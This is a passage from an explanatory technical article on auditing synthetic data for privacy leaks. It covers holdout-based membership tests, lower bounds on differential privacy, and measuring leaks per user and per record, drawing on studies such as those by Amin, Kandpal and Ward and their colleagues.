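The same count can show that a generator fails to satisfy a claimed privacy guarantee. Before anyone sees the output, the odds that a given record is in the training set are p / (1 − p). Under ε-differential privacy, including that record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can therefore multiply the odds by at most e^ε. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives a limit of

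q = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

With an even split and ε = 1, q is 73%, the same limit that Steinke and colleagues derived for guesses about canaries. With the hospital's split of 75% training and 25% holdout, q is 89%. The statement of one theorem in the Google paper has a misprint, e^ε in place of e^(−ε). The proof has the correct sign, and the misprinted sign would make the limit fall as the guarantee became weaker.

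To test a claimed ε, the assessor replaces p with q in the expected value of T and keeps the same margin. She can also work backwards to find the smallest ε that the matches do not rule out:

ε ≥ ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

With an even split, the first term is zero. For the Finance identifiers, the bound is ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36.

This bound is low because of the phantoms. It depends on how strongly a typical match suggests membership, and more than a third of the matches came from the holdout half. If the generator had produced the same 221 excess identifiers and no phantoms, the bound would have been much higher, although the same number of details would have leaked. A low bound therefore doesn't mean that few people are affected.

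### When 1,358 matches count as about three

In another experiment, Amin and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite New York Times comments without repeating whole sentences or including personal information. The output contained 1,368 rare strings from the original comments, and 1,358 of these (99.3%) came from the training half. That share is far higher than for the Finance identifiers, but the lower bound was only 0.308 and the test did not reject the null hypothesis.

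The reason is that the matches were concentrated in a few comments. The coin assigns whole records, so if one comment contains 500 matched strings, all 500 land in the same half. The sum Σd_i² in the margin accounts for this, because a record with 500 matches adds 250,000 to the sum, whereas 500 records with one match each add only 500 in total.

Overlapping strings make the problem worse. A copied passage of 60 words contains 50 runs of 11 words, 49 runs of 12 words and so on, for a total of 455 strings. Three such passages would produce 1,365 matches, almost exactly the number in the experiment.

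The effective number of independent matches is

(Σd_i)² / Σd_i².

The reported bound implies that this was about 3.2 for the New York Times comments, so the evidence is about as strong as three coin flips that all came up heads, which happens one time in eight. For the 763 Finance identifiers, the same calculation gives about 500.

With an even split, the test can't reject with fewer than six effectively independent matches, even if they all come from the training half. The New York Times result was therefore bound to be inconclusive. With the hospital's split of 75% to 25%, the minimum rises to 24, because most phantoms would fall in the training set anyway. These minimums are high partly because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. If each matched record contained one detail, an exact binomial calculation would require only five matches for the even split and eleven for the hospital's.

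An assessor who read the copied passages might reasonably be more worried than the test result suggests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a short match proves little, but that a model is so much more likely to produce some longer texts if it has memorised them that coincidence is not a credible explanation. The feature-match test ignores the evidence in a match's length and wording, and counts a copied paragraph and a common name as the same kind of match.

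### One guess per record

The user-match test avoids the clustering problem by counting each record once. The assessor gives every record a score, such as the number of its rare details that appear in the output or its similarity to the closest synthetic text. She flags records that score above a threshold as likely members and makes no guess about the rest.

If she flags r records and w of them are in the training set, she compares w to a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability q, where q is the limit derived above.

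Suppose she flags 100 patients. With an even split, at least 59 would have to be in the training set for her to reject the hypothesis that the generator learned nothing. With the hospital's split, she would need at least 83. The false-alarm rate holds only if she sets the threshold without looking at the membership labels. Otherwise, she could choose a threshold that happened to give a favourable result by chance.

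This is the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues, with real records in place of canaries. Amin and colleagues extended the proof from even splits to any value of p. The assessor can also compute an AUC from the scores to compare the method with other membership inference attacks.

### Rewritten text

Rewriting gave the clearest leaks, even though the model was instructed to leave out personal information. Amin and colleagues tested it on six datasets: Finance, the New York Times comments, LinkedIn job postings, tweets, and two collections about fictitious people, Panorama (their online posts) and Panorama+ (their profiles). The table shows the matches from training and holdout records; a bound above 0.5 means the test rejects.

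| Dataset | Identifiers: training / holdout | Lower bound | Strings: training / holdout | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17 / 14 | 0.315 | 26,602 / 1,676 | 0.792 |
| New York Times | None reported | – | 1,358 / 10 | 0.308 |
| Panorama | 37 / 2 | 0.743 | 8,293 / 69 | 0.548 |
| Panorama+ | 1 / 1 | 0 | 23 / 20 | 0.131 |
| Job postings | 116 / 5 | 0.836 | 4,492 / 3,753 | 0.456 |
| Tweets | None reported | – | 127 / 1 | 0.533 |

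The job postings show why each kind of detail needs its own control. Nearly all the matching identifiers came from the training half, so the rewriting model had clearly passed some on. But it also reproduced 3,753 strings of at least 11 words from advertisements it had not been given, probably because employers use a lot of standard language that a model learns from reading many job advertisements. An assessor who searched only for long copied strings, with no holdout set, would have counted thousands of possible coincidences as leaks.

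The embeddings revealed leaks in the New York Times comments that the string test had missed. The user-match attack reached an AUC of 0.93 on the comments, and the lower bound on ε was 5.28. To get a bound this high at 95% confidence, the assessor has to flag at least about 590 comments, with none from the holdout half. The tweets were almost as exposed, with an AUC of 0.86 and a bound of 5.01.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the model produced one synthetic text for every training record. The synthetic text nearest to a training comment may be that comment's own paraphrase, whereas holdout comments were never paraphrased. The experiment is strong evidence against rewriting as a way to anonymise text, but we can infer less from it about generators that learn from a whole dataset and then write new records.

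A single pair of similar texts is also weaker evidence than the overall comparison. Amin and colleagues illustrate leaks of meaning with a fictitious childcare worker called Richard Hunt, whose closest synthetic match has the same name and job but a different birth date and parents. The match may be an altered copy of his record, or it may describe another Richard Hunt. Two paired profiles from Panorama+ share a surname and many general attributes, but their first names, licence numbers and credit scores differ. Much of that similarity could come from the profiles' standard format.

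### Fine-tuning with and without differential privacy

For the three datasets with invented personal information, Amin and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with DP-SGD (ε = 10), which adds noise during training. The table shows the identifier matches.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning: training / holdout | Lower bound | DP-SGD: training / holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 / 271 | 0.590 | 15 / 11 |
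| Panorama | 39 / 16 | 0.544 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 / 230 | 0.556 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejected the null hypothesis for all three ordinarily fine-tuned models and for none of those trained with DP-SGD. It also did not reject for the DP-SGD models when string matches were used. On Finance, for example, 7,269 matched strings came from the training data and 6,424 from the holdout data, and the lower bound of 0.458 was too low to reject.

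Amin and colleagues conclude that this confirms the value of formal privacy protection. The number of leaks does seem to have fallen sharply, but the evidence is weaker than "no rejection" might suggest. Only 26 identifiers matched on Finance, so the test would have rejected only if at least 21 of them came from training. Holdout matches also fell, from 271 to 11. Fewer leaks cannot explain that drop, because holdout matches are never leaks. The model trained with noise had probably learned less about what identifiers in these documents look like, so it produced fewer realistic ones of any kind.

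The results also don't verify the guarantee of ε = 10. Almost no result could contradict it, since more than 99.99% of the matches could come from the training data without violating it. The audit can fairly easily expose violations of a stricter guarantee, such as ε = 0.1.

### The comparison with canaries

Amin and colleagues compared their user-match attack, which needs one generator run, with the word-pair canary attack, which needs five. The table gives the AUCs.

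| Generator and dataset | Strings | Embeddings | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Finance | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Rewriting, New York Times | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Rewriting, Panorama | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Rewriting, Panorama+ | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Rewriting, job postings | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Rewriting, tweets | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, Finance | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
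| Fine-tuning, Panorama | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning, Panorama+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

For rewriting, the better of the two new scores beats the canaries on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. For fine-tuning, the advantage is much smaller, and the canaries beat both scores on Panorama+. The better score varies so much that an assessor should calculate both and allow for having made two attempts.

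The two methods have different targets, though. The new attack targets real records, and its embedding version targets only the most unusual ones. The canary attack targets 1,000 planted texts, half of which were in the training data. The original canary experiments reached AUCs of around 0.7 with 12 copies of each canary, whereas Amin and colleagues describe no repeated copies. A single copy is much harder to detect, so the canary scores near 0.5 are not evidence that the method fails when used as designed. They do suggest that weak canaries can make a leaky release look safe, whereas a test on real records does not depend on well-designed canaries.

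Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries by fine-tuning a second language model on the synthetic text. They then checked whether this model assigned a higher probability to the planted texts than to similar texts that they had left out. The second model can combine many slight shifts in wording and topic, even if no synthetic text resembles a canary. In their tests on Enron emails, with ten copies of each canary, this method was far more sensitive than counting word pairs. The second model could sometimes complete the last ten tokens (words or parts of words) of a planted text from the preceding 50.

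This attack needs only one synthetic dataset, but it requires training the second model, which can take as much compute as training the generator. Amin and colleagues did not compare their method with this attack.

### What the test requires and what it can miss

The data owner has to split the records at random before training. All of one person's records should go on the same side of the split. A customer who buys a finished synthetic dataset cannot run the test, and neither can a hospital that has already trained on every record. The hospital could train a new generator on a random half of its patients, but it would then be auditing a different release.

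For some data, no suitable control exists. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gives the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of language models. Because Conan Doyle is dead, he cannot write new ones to serve as a holdout. An assessor can at best compare the stories with other mystery stories or ordinary English prose, which gives a less exact baseline.

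When the test does not reject, the assessor has learned only that the matches she looked for could be due to chance. She may have missed a leak because she searched for the wrong kind of detail, as with the strings in the New York Times comments, or because the leak produces no matches. The DP-SGD output for Panorama+ contained no rare identifiers or strings from either half, yet the canary attack on it reached an AUC of 0.56. With 500 canaries in each group, that is about three standard errors above guessing.

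The generator may also have memorised more than the synthetic text shows. On Panorama with planted canaries, an attack with access to the fine-tuned model reached an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the best attack on the synthetic text. Amin and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of synthetic texts, which reveal only part of what the model has stored. A hospital whose 100,000 letters pass the test would therefore need to repeat it before releasing a million.

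The hardest leak to detect is one that affects a single person. Keinan and colleagues used "Name and Shame" to show this limit of single-run audits, which also applies here. If the synthetic letters contained the complete medical history of the man with four heart attacks, and nothing about anyone else, hundreds of strings might match. But all of them would depend on one coin flip, so the feature-match test could not reject the null hypothesis.

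## Measuring the leak per user instead of per record

So far the hospital's table has had one row per patient, so a coin flip for a row was also a coin flip for a person. Real hospitals also record visits, tests and prescriptions. Suppose the man with four heart attacks has made 25 visits, and the hospital adds a second table with one row per visit. The assessor now has to decide whether to test for the presence of a visit or of the man.

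Measuring the leak per user instead of per record can change the result considerably. If a user has 25 visits, each stored as a record, the faint traces of those visits add up. A privacy guarantee for one visit gives much weaker protection to all 25 together, and the links between visits can reveal something that no single visit does.

### What counts as one unit

The unit of privacy is the set of data that a guarantee protects, or a test tries to detect, as a whole. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of differentially private synthetic data, describes four sizes of unit.

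| Unit | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| One record | One visit |
| Part of a user's data | One patient's visits in one month |
| All of a user's data | All of one patient's visits, tests and prescriptions |
| A group's data | All the patients of one hospital in a network |

They recommend that the guarantee cover at least all of a user's data whenever possible. In one of their examples, a customer talks to a bank's assistant many times, and a guarantee for each conversation may not stop a model from memorising an account number that appears in several of them. Very large units, such as whole hospitals, are impractical because fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. No network has that many hospitals, though a company may well have that many users.

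Users don't correspond exactly to people. One person may have two accounts, and a family may share one. An email concerns its recipients as well as its sender, and several relatives may write about one person's illness. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore expect most systems to protect account numbers or user names rather than people in the strict sense.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose an attack on single visits has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

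AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18. An attacker who knows n of a patient's visits can average their scores. The gap stays the same, but independent noise shrinks by a factor of √n, so the AUC rises to Φ(√n × d / √2).

A patient's visits resemble one another, however, so their scores will rarely be independent. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n visits are worth only

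n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table shows how much a modest correlation matters.

| Visits averaged | AUC if independent | AUC if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

With a correlation of 0.1, no number of visits provides more evidence than ten independent ones would, so the AUC never gets much above 0.65. These figures are only illustrative, and how much evidence accumulates in practice depends on the data.

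Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured it for text. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on emails, Reddit comments or news articles, and tried to tell whether a particular user's writing was in the training data. For the news articles, each website counted as a user. The attacker had m texts by the user, none of which the model had seen in fine-tuning, and calculated

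score = (1/m) × Σ log(p_model(x) / p_reference(x)),

where p is the probability that each model assigns to text x, and the reference model is GPT-Neo before fine-tuning.

The AUC was 0.62 with one article per website and 0.68 with 50. If the scores had been independent and normal, 50 articles would have given an AUC of about 0.98. By the formula above, the 50 articles were only as informative as two or three independent ones. The attack was stronger on Enron emails, where the AUC was 0.73 with a single email and 0.88 with all the emails available to the attacker.

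This attack queries the fine-tuned model for probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to a released file. An assessor could fine-tune a second model on the synthetic text and query that instead, but the results would probably be weaker.

Similarity between a user's records can also help the attacker. If a man visits the same clinic every Monday, each visit strengthens the same pattern in the training data, which widens the gap between members and non-members. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) describes attacks on published counts of how many people were in each place at each time. People with regular habits were easier to detect than those who moved sporadically, and attacks were very accurate when groups were small. Kandpal and colleagues produced a similar effect by inserting the same ten-token phrase into every comment by a Reddit user, which raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. An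 email signature could have the same effect.

An attacker can also combine evidence without averaging it. *Privacy-Preserving Multiple Tensor Factorization for Synthesizing Large-Scale Location Traces with Cluster-Specific Features* (2019) tests synthetic location traces, which are artificial records of people's movements. The attacker estimates how often the target moves from each place to each other place, then decides for each synthetic trace whether the generator based it on that person. If the answer is yes for any trace, the attacker calls the target a member.

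This rule suits a generator that copies one person's habits into a single trace, because averaging would dilute such a leak. But it needs a very strict threshold. If each trace has a 0.1% chance of a false "yes", and the chances are independent, a release of 1,000 traces would wrongly flag 63% of non-members. The paper reports the best result over many thresholds, but a real attacker could not pick the best threshold without knowing who the members were. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) also examines movement data, using a membership attack and an attempt to link synthetic trajectories to users.

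### A guarantee for one record, shared by many

Differential privacy makes the effect of several records easy to calculate. Suppose the hospital's generator guarantees ε = 1 for each visit. Removing one of the man's visits changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e. Removing a second can change it by another factor of e, and so on. For a patient with k visits, the total factor is at most

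e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε),

so the guarantee for the whole patient is kε. This property is known as group privacy.

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 0.27% limit on the share of members an attack can find therefore applies only to patients with one visit each. The limit rises to about 15% for patients with five visits. For those with seven it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attack at that false positive rate. The man with 25 visits has a guarantee of ε = 25, which gives him almost no protection.

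The protection weakens gradually. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that if a person has two accounts in a system that guarantees ε = 1 per account, their ε might rise to 2, but not to infinity. The same reasoning applies to a medical secret that five relatives mention in their messages. The actual leak may also be much smaller than kε, because the calculation assumes the worst case for every record.

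A hospital that wants ε = 1 per patient can limit each patient to x rows and run the generator with ε = 1/x per row. With a limit of 25 rows, ε is 0.04 per row and the generator needs roughly 25 times as much noise. If the guarantee includes a δ, δ must also shrink, by somewhat more than a factor of x. A limit of five rows would require less noise but discard most of the man's history. Ponomareva and colleagues say that finding better methods for tabular data in which users have different numbers of rows is an open problem.

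The hospital could instead combine each patient's visits into one long record, so that each patient has exactly one record. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* uses one record per patient in this way and concludes that such models preserve privacy. That conclusion is based on the failure of particular attacks, which doesn't guarantee privacy.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) lists repeated participation by the same user as a problem when a company synthesises text from data on people's devices. Each time a user's data enters the calculation, it uses up more of the privacy budget, even if the user contributes only one text at a time.

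Kandpal and colleagues tested per-record protection in practice. They trained the model on Enron emails with a privacy guarantee for each email, then ran an attack that targeted the senders.

| ε per email | AUC for senders |
|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.65 |

The median sender had 279 emails, about 250 of them in the training data. A guarantee of ε = 2 per email therefore becomes about ε = 500 for that sender, which is too weak to offer any meaningful protection. The noise still made the attack much less accurate, but some of that drop probably came from the model learning less overall, since it also became much worse at predicting emails.

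With false positives limited to 1%, the attack found 4.4% of senders without the guarantee and 9–10% with it. The test had only 136 senders in total, and these percentages correspond to three people and six or seven people respectively, so the difference doesn't show that the guarantee made privacy worse.

Limiting the amount of data per user worked better in one test. For artificial users who repeated a characteristic phrase in every news article, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles per user to almost 0.5 with five. Kandpal and colleagues warn that such limits are practical only with many users, because otherwise too little data remains.

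### Splitting by user

A holdout set tests the leak per patient only if no patient is in both halves. If the hospital assigns each visit to a half by coin flip, the man with 25 visits will almost certainly have some in the training set and some in the holdout set. Asking whether he is a member then makes no sense, because the generator learned from him even though some of his visits were held out.

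His holdout visits are also a poor control. The generator may learn his habits from the 12 or so visits in the training set and produce synthetic visits that resemble all 25. The holdout visits would then match the synthetic data about as well as the training visits, and the assessor would mistake a leak for a coincidence.

Kandpal and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an attack that identified which Enron senders were in the fine-tuning data, with an AUC of 0.88, using only texts that were not in that data. As fine-tuning continued, the model got better at predicting new texts by users it had trained on and worse at predicting texts by everyone else. It had learned something about the users and not just memorised their texts. An assessor who used new texts by those users as "non-members" would have hidden most of the effect.

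The audit by Amin and colleagues may have this weakness on one of its datasets, Panorama. In their theory, a data point is everything belonging to one user, but they describe the experiments as splitting the data record by record. Panorama contains 384,789 records from 9,674 fictitious users, or about 40 online posts each. If they flipped a coin for each post, the chance that all the posts of a user with 40 landed in the same half was about one in 550 billion.

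A split by post would also affect the search for rare details. Suppose a user gives their phone number in eight posts. If the assessor lists only details that occur in exactly one post, she will miss the number, although repetition makes a model more likely to memorise it. If she lists details that belong to exactly one user, the number will probably be in both halves, and a real leak will also count as a phantom.

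The attacks on the fine-tuned Panorama model barely beat guessing. With a split by post, their AUCs would measure how well an attacker can tell one of a user's posts from another, and detecting the user might be much easier than that. Panorama+ doesn't have this problem, because it contains one profile per user. The problem should also be smaller for rewritten text, since the rewriting model handles each post separately.

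The positive findings on Panorama would still hold if the data were split by post, because an excess of training matches would be evidence that particular posts leaked. But if the test didn't reject, that would not be evidence that the users are safe.

To measure the leak per user, the assessor flips one coin for each user and puts all of that user's records in the same half. In the feature-match test, d_i then counts the matches for a user, and in the user-match test, the assessor makes one guess per user. This usually widens the margin of error because there are fewer independent coin flips. A test on 10,000 visits by 100 patients has a sample size closer to 100 than to 10,000.

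### Users as connected records

Averaging scores treats a patient's visits as separate records. It ignores how many visits there are and which ones belong together, although a generator may memorise this information. In *Finding Connections*, Ward and colleagues propose MT-MIA (multi-table membership inference attack), which examines all of a user's linked records together. The attack needs only the synthetic database and a description of how its tables are linked.

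The hospital's database might have a patients table, a visits table and a prescriptions table. Each visit contains a patient number, and each prescription contains a visit number. Ward and colleagues turn such a database into a graph, with a node for every row and an edge for every reference from one row to another. A user is a connected subgraph. For the man with four heart attacks, this subgraph contains his patient node and the nodes for his 25 visits and their prescriptions.

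They then prove that if the training and holdout sets have no rows in common and no edge runs between them, any connected subgraph that is partly in the training set is entirely in it. For example, if one of the man's prescriptions were in the training set and one of his visits were in the holdout set, a path would lead from the prescription to the visit, because his records are connected. Some edge on that path would have to cross from the training set to the holdout set, which contradicts the assumption.

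An attacker who can show that a single prescription was in the training data therefore knows that the man's entire history was too. The attacker learns only that the generator trained on the other records, not what they contain. Ward and colleagues conclude that a user's records are only as private as the most exposed of them. The theorem requires the hospital to split the data by user, and it fails if the hospital assigns visits to the two sets separately.

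### How MT-MIA works

MT-MIA has to compare whole histories, which differ in length and can't fit into one row of columns. It uses a graph neural network to turn each history into a list of 1,024 numbers:

1. Each row starts with its own column values. The network repeatedly updates every row with information from the rows linked to it, and learns how much weight to give each of them. It uses different parameters for different kinds of row and link.
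2. The network produces one list of numbers for the main row (here, the patient) and another for all the linked rows together. Ward and colleagues call these z_parent and z_context.
3. It combines them into z_final = z_parent + g × φ(z_context). Here φ is a learned transformation, and g is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that control how much the linked rows contribute.
4. To train the network, the attacker makes it reconstruct both the patient's column values and the sum of the linked rows' values from z_final. This requires no membership labels, and the attacker trains only on synthetic data.

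The score for a real user h is the distance to the most similar synthetic user s, with a minus sign:

f(h) = −(the smallest ‖z_final(h) − z_final(s)‖ over all synthetic users s).

This is the nearest-row attack again, except that it measures distance between summaries of whole histories.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the idea with 1,000 artificial customers who have 100 transactions each, and non-members who have one each. All the column values are random numbers from the same distribution, so only the number of transactions distinguishes the groups. Attacks that use the customer row, or the customer row with one transaction attached, do no better than guessing, while MT-MIA reaches an AUC of 0.999.

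Ward and colleagues acknowledge that counting transactions would have worked equally well, but they point out that MT-MIA finds the pattern without anyone having to specify it in advance. However, the example doesn't demonstrate a privacy leak, because the members and non-members come from different populations. A generator trained on *other* customers with 100 transactions would have given the same result. Randomly splitting one population into members and non-members would have removed the difference.

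### Results on real databases

The main experiments do use members and non-members from the same source. Ward and colleagues trained three generators on each of three databases, with 1,000 users in the training set and 1,000 in the holdout set. The databases cover Californian households and their residents, airline customers and their activity, and Airbnb users and their browsing sessions. For comparison, they ran three established attacks on the main table alone. The table below gives the result of the best of these attacks first and that of MT-MIA second, both averaged over three runs.

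| Generator | Database | AUC | Members found, no false positives | Members found, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | California | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0% / 7% | 11% / 15% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airbnb | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0% / 1% | 6% / 9% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airlines | 0.69 / 0.66 | 7% / 17% | 12% / 31% |
| RelDiff | California | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0% / 15% | 13% / 22% |
| RelDiff | Airbnb | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0% / 3% | 2% / 6% |
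| RelDiff | Airlines | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |
| RealTabFormer | California | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| RealTabFormer | Airbnb | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| RealTabFormer | Airlines | 0.54 / 0.51 | 1% / 1% | 5% / 3% |

MT-MIA had a lower AUC than the best single-table attack in six of the nine combinations. But it was better at identifying a few users with great confidence, which matters more for privacy than average performance. With RelDiff on the Californian data, it found about 150 of the 1,000 households without flagging any non-members, while the single-table attacks found none.

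The result for ClavaDDPM on the same data is much less certain. It averages 7% across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so a single run may account for most of the average. The results for RelDiff on California (15%, with a standard deviation of 3 points) and ClavaDDPM on Airlines (17%, also with a standard deviation of 3 points) are more reliable.

MT-MIA showed almost no gain against RealTabFormer. RealTabFormer's synthetic databases reproduced the links between tables poorly, and on the airline data it scored only 0.06 out of 1 for matching the number of linked rows per customer. Ward and colleagues reasonably infer that MT-MIA had little structure to exploit. RealTabFormer still isn't safe, because the single-table attacks had some success against it, and it leaked the most of the nine generators in the same group's comparison of single tables.

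In his dissertation, Ward summarises these results as showing that single-table attacks systematically underestimate the leak per user. The strictest measure supports this for two of the three generators, but the AUCs do not. An assessor would do better to run both kinds of attack than only one. The MT-MIA runs took about an hour of computing in total, compared with about 450 hours to train and sample RelDiff.

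In ClavaDDPM, the leak can be in different places. The next table gives the share of members found with no false positives in the best runs, for each MT-MIA summary the attacker used.

| Database | Main table, original columns | z_parent | z_context | z_final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 2.8% |
| Airbnb | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Airlines | 5.5% | 35.6% | 0.2% | 15.5% |

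On the Californian data, the linked rows exposed households, and combining them with the main row hid most of the evidence. On the airline data, the summary of the main row worked best. That summary already contains some information from linked rows, because the network passes information along the edges before producing it. An attacker doesn't know in advance which summary to use, so Ward and colleagues choose the combined one. An assessor can check all three summaries, which also helps to locate the leak, but should account for having made three attempts.

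### Are the links or the extra records responsible?

Ward and colleagues also attacked the linked rows of ClavaDDPM's databases one at a time, again using the distance to the nearest synthetic row, and compared the results with those of MT-MIA.

| Database | AUC, single linked rows | AUC, MT-MIA | Found at 1% false positives, single linked rows | Found at 1% false positives, MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
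| Airbnb | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1% | 9% |
| Airlines | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1% | 21% |
| California | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4% | 13% |

A browsing session that looks safe by itself can thus belong to a user whom an attacker can detect. This supports the theorem's practical lesson, but it doesn't show that the links caused the leak. On the Airbnb data, the user's main row alone gave an AUC of 0.79, and the linked sessions added almost nothing to average performance.

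The experiments also lack an obvious comparison with attacking every linked row separately and averaging the scores for each user. For Airbnb, this probably would not have helped much. Users had about 24 sessions each, and averaging 24 independent scores with an AUC of 0.51 gives an AUC of only about 0.55. But California households had about 2.8 residents, and an AUC of 0.75 per resident would rise to about 0.87 per household if the scores were independent and normal, or about 0.79 with a correlation of 0.5. Either would beat MT-MIA's 0.69, although not necessarily at a low false positive rate.

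Until someone runs this comparison, it's unclear how much of MT-MIA's advantage comes from the structure of the links and how much from having more records per user. The results could also understate the risk, because Ward and colleagues removed dates and free text from the databases. A sequence of admission dates might identify a patient better than anything else in the file.

### Why single-table attacks won the MIDST contest

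The MIDST contest included tracks in which teams attacked several linked tables from the Czech bank. Shafieinejad and colleagues, who organised it, expected these attacks to do at least as well as those on a single table, since a team could ignore the extra tables, but the winning scores were lower. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best black-box attack found 23% of members when attacking several tables and 25% when attacking one. For white-box attacks, the figures were 35% and 46%.

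According to Ward and colleagues, the overall winner ignored the additional tables, and teams that used them often did worse. The organisers used different generators for single and linked tables, which confounds the comparison between tracks. Still, the contest suggests that extra tables don't automatically make an attack stronger.

The competition reveals less about the leak per user, because teams had to identify individual transactions rather than bank clients. The full dataset has about a million transactions from more than 5,300 clients, nearly 190 each, and each model trained on only 20,000 of them. If the organisers sampled transactions individually, a typical client had about four in the training set and many more outside it. Evidence that a client was in the training data would then hardly help a team decide whether a particular transaction was. MT-MIA's theorem would not apply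 either, because edges would connect members to non-members through their shared client.

### When users share records

The same difficulty arises in any database where people share rows. Suppose the hospital adds a table of doctors and links each visit to the doctor who was on duty. The man with four heart attacks is then connected to every other patient of his cardiologist and, through their other doctors, to most of the hospital's patients. No split can put all the records connected to him on one side without putting nearly everyone else's there too. The cardiologist's row will belong to both members and non-members, so finding it in the training data reveals nothing about the man.

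Ward and colleagues note that their network can still process such a database, but the assessor has to decide which rows belong to a user. For patients, the hospital could include their visits and prescriptions and treat the doctors' table as background information shared by both halves. That test would not measure the exposure of the doctors, whose working hours and prescribing habits are also in the data. The assessor would need a second split, by doctor, and another run of the generator to measure that.

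## How risk differs from one person to the next

Counting all of a patient's records together gives one result per patient, but assessors usually report only the average over all patients. That average can look reassuring even when the release badly exposes some people. Suppose an attack detects 90 of the hospital's 9,000 training patients with an AUC of 0.95 and does no better than chance on the rest. The average AUC is then about 0.505, which most assessors would treat as no leak.

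A per-person risk profile lists a separate result for each patient, so it shows how many patients exceed a given level of risk and which ones. It is much harder to produce than an average, because a single release gives each patient only one attack score, and one high score may be due to chance. To measure the risk to one person, the assessor has to run the generator many times, including that person's record in half the runs. The person's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the record scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it.

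### A survey of every record

Yao and colleagues attacked only 100 outliers per combination of dataset and generator in their main experiments, because each target required 1,000 shadow models and another 1,000 runs to measure the attack's success. For the Adult dataset with a Bayesian network, they attacked all 1,000 training records and measured the risk to each.

Although every synthetic table passed the distance tests, one person in five was measurably exposed (200 records had an AUC of at least 0.6) and about one in twenty was severely exposed (54 had an AUC of at least 0.8). With 500 runs on each side, the AUC of an attack that does no better than chance has a standard error of only about 0.02, so luck can't explain the results for those 200 records.

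The survey also shows how hard it is to find these people in advance. Yao and colleagues had chosen their 100 outliers with the Achilles score, which Meeus and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a cheap way to identify vulnerable records without attacking them. The score is a record's average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the real data:

A(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, x_j), where x₁ to x_k are the neighbours.

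The man with four heart attacks would score highly, because even the patients most similar to him are quite different.

The Achilles score found more of the 200 exposed records than random selection, which would have picked about 20. But it listed only 100 records, so it missed at least 100 of the exposed ones. Yao and colleagues don't say how many of the 54 most exposed records it missed. The score also uses only the real data, so it produces the same list for every generator, even if different generators expose different people.

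### Redrawing the dataset or keeping it

In this survey, half of the test runs used the actual training set, and the other half used the same set with a random record in place of the target. Most earlier studies of individual targets drew a new dataset for every run. Krčo, Guépin and colleagues (2025) compare the two procedures in *Lost in the Averages*, calling the first the model-seeded game and the second the traditional game.

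For the man with four heart attacks, the traditional game works like this:

1. The challenger draws a new dataset from the patient population.
2. He flips a coin and, on heads, adds the man's record.
3. He trains the generator on this dataset with a new random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.
4. The attacker guesses whether the man was in the dataset.

In the model-seeded game, the challenger uses the hospital's actual training set in every run. He leaves the man's record in if the coin lands heads and replaces it with a random patient's if it lands tails. The last two steps are the same.

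A person's risk depends on who else is in the data. A man may be the only patient with four heart attacks in a hospital's training set, but the traditional game averages his risk over many redrawn datasets, including ones with similar patients, who make him harder to detect. The hospital will release a table based only on the original dataset, so this average can understate his risk.

More runs don't solve this problem. Write α_D for the attack's false positive rate on dataset D. As the number of runs grows, the rate in the model-seeded game approaches α_D for the hospital's own dataset, while the rate in the traditional game approaches the average of α_D over all possible datasets. The same applies to the share of members that the attack misses. With N runs on each side, each measured rate is within

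√(ln(2/ρ) / (2N))

of its limit with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. For 500 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 6 percentage points. That precision is enough to recognise a badly exposed person, but not to measure an attack's success at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

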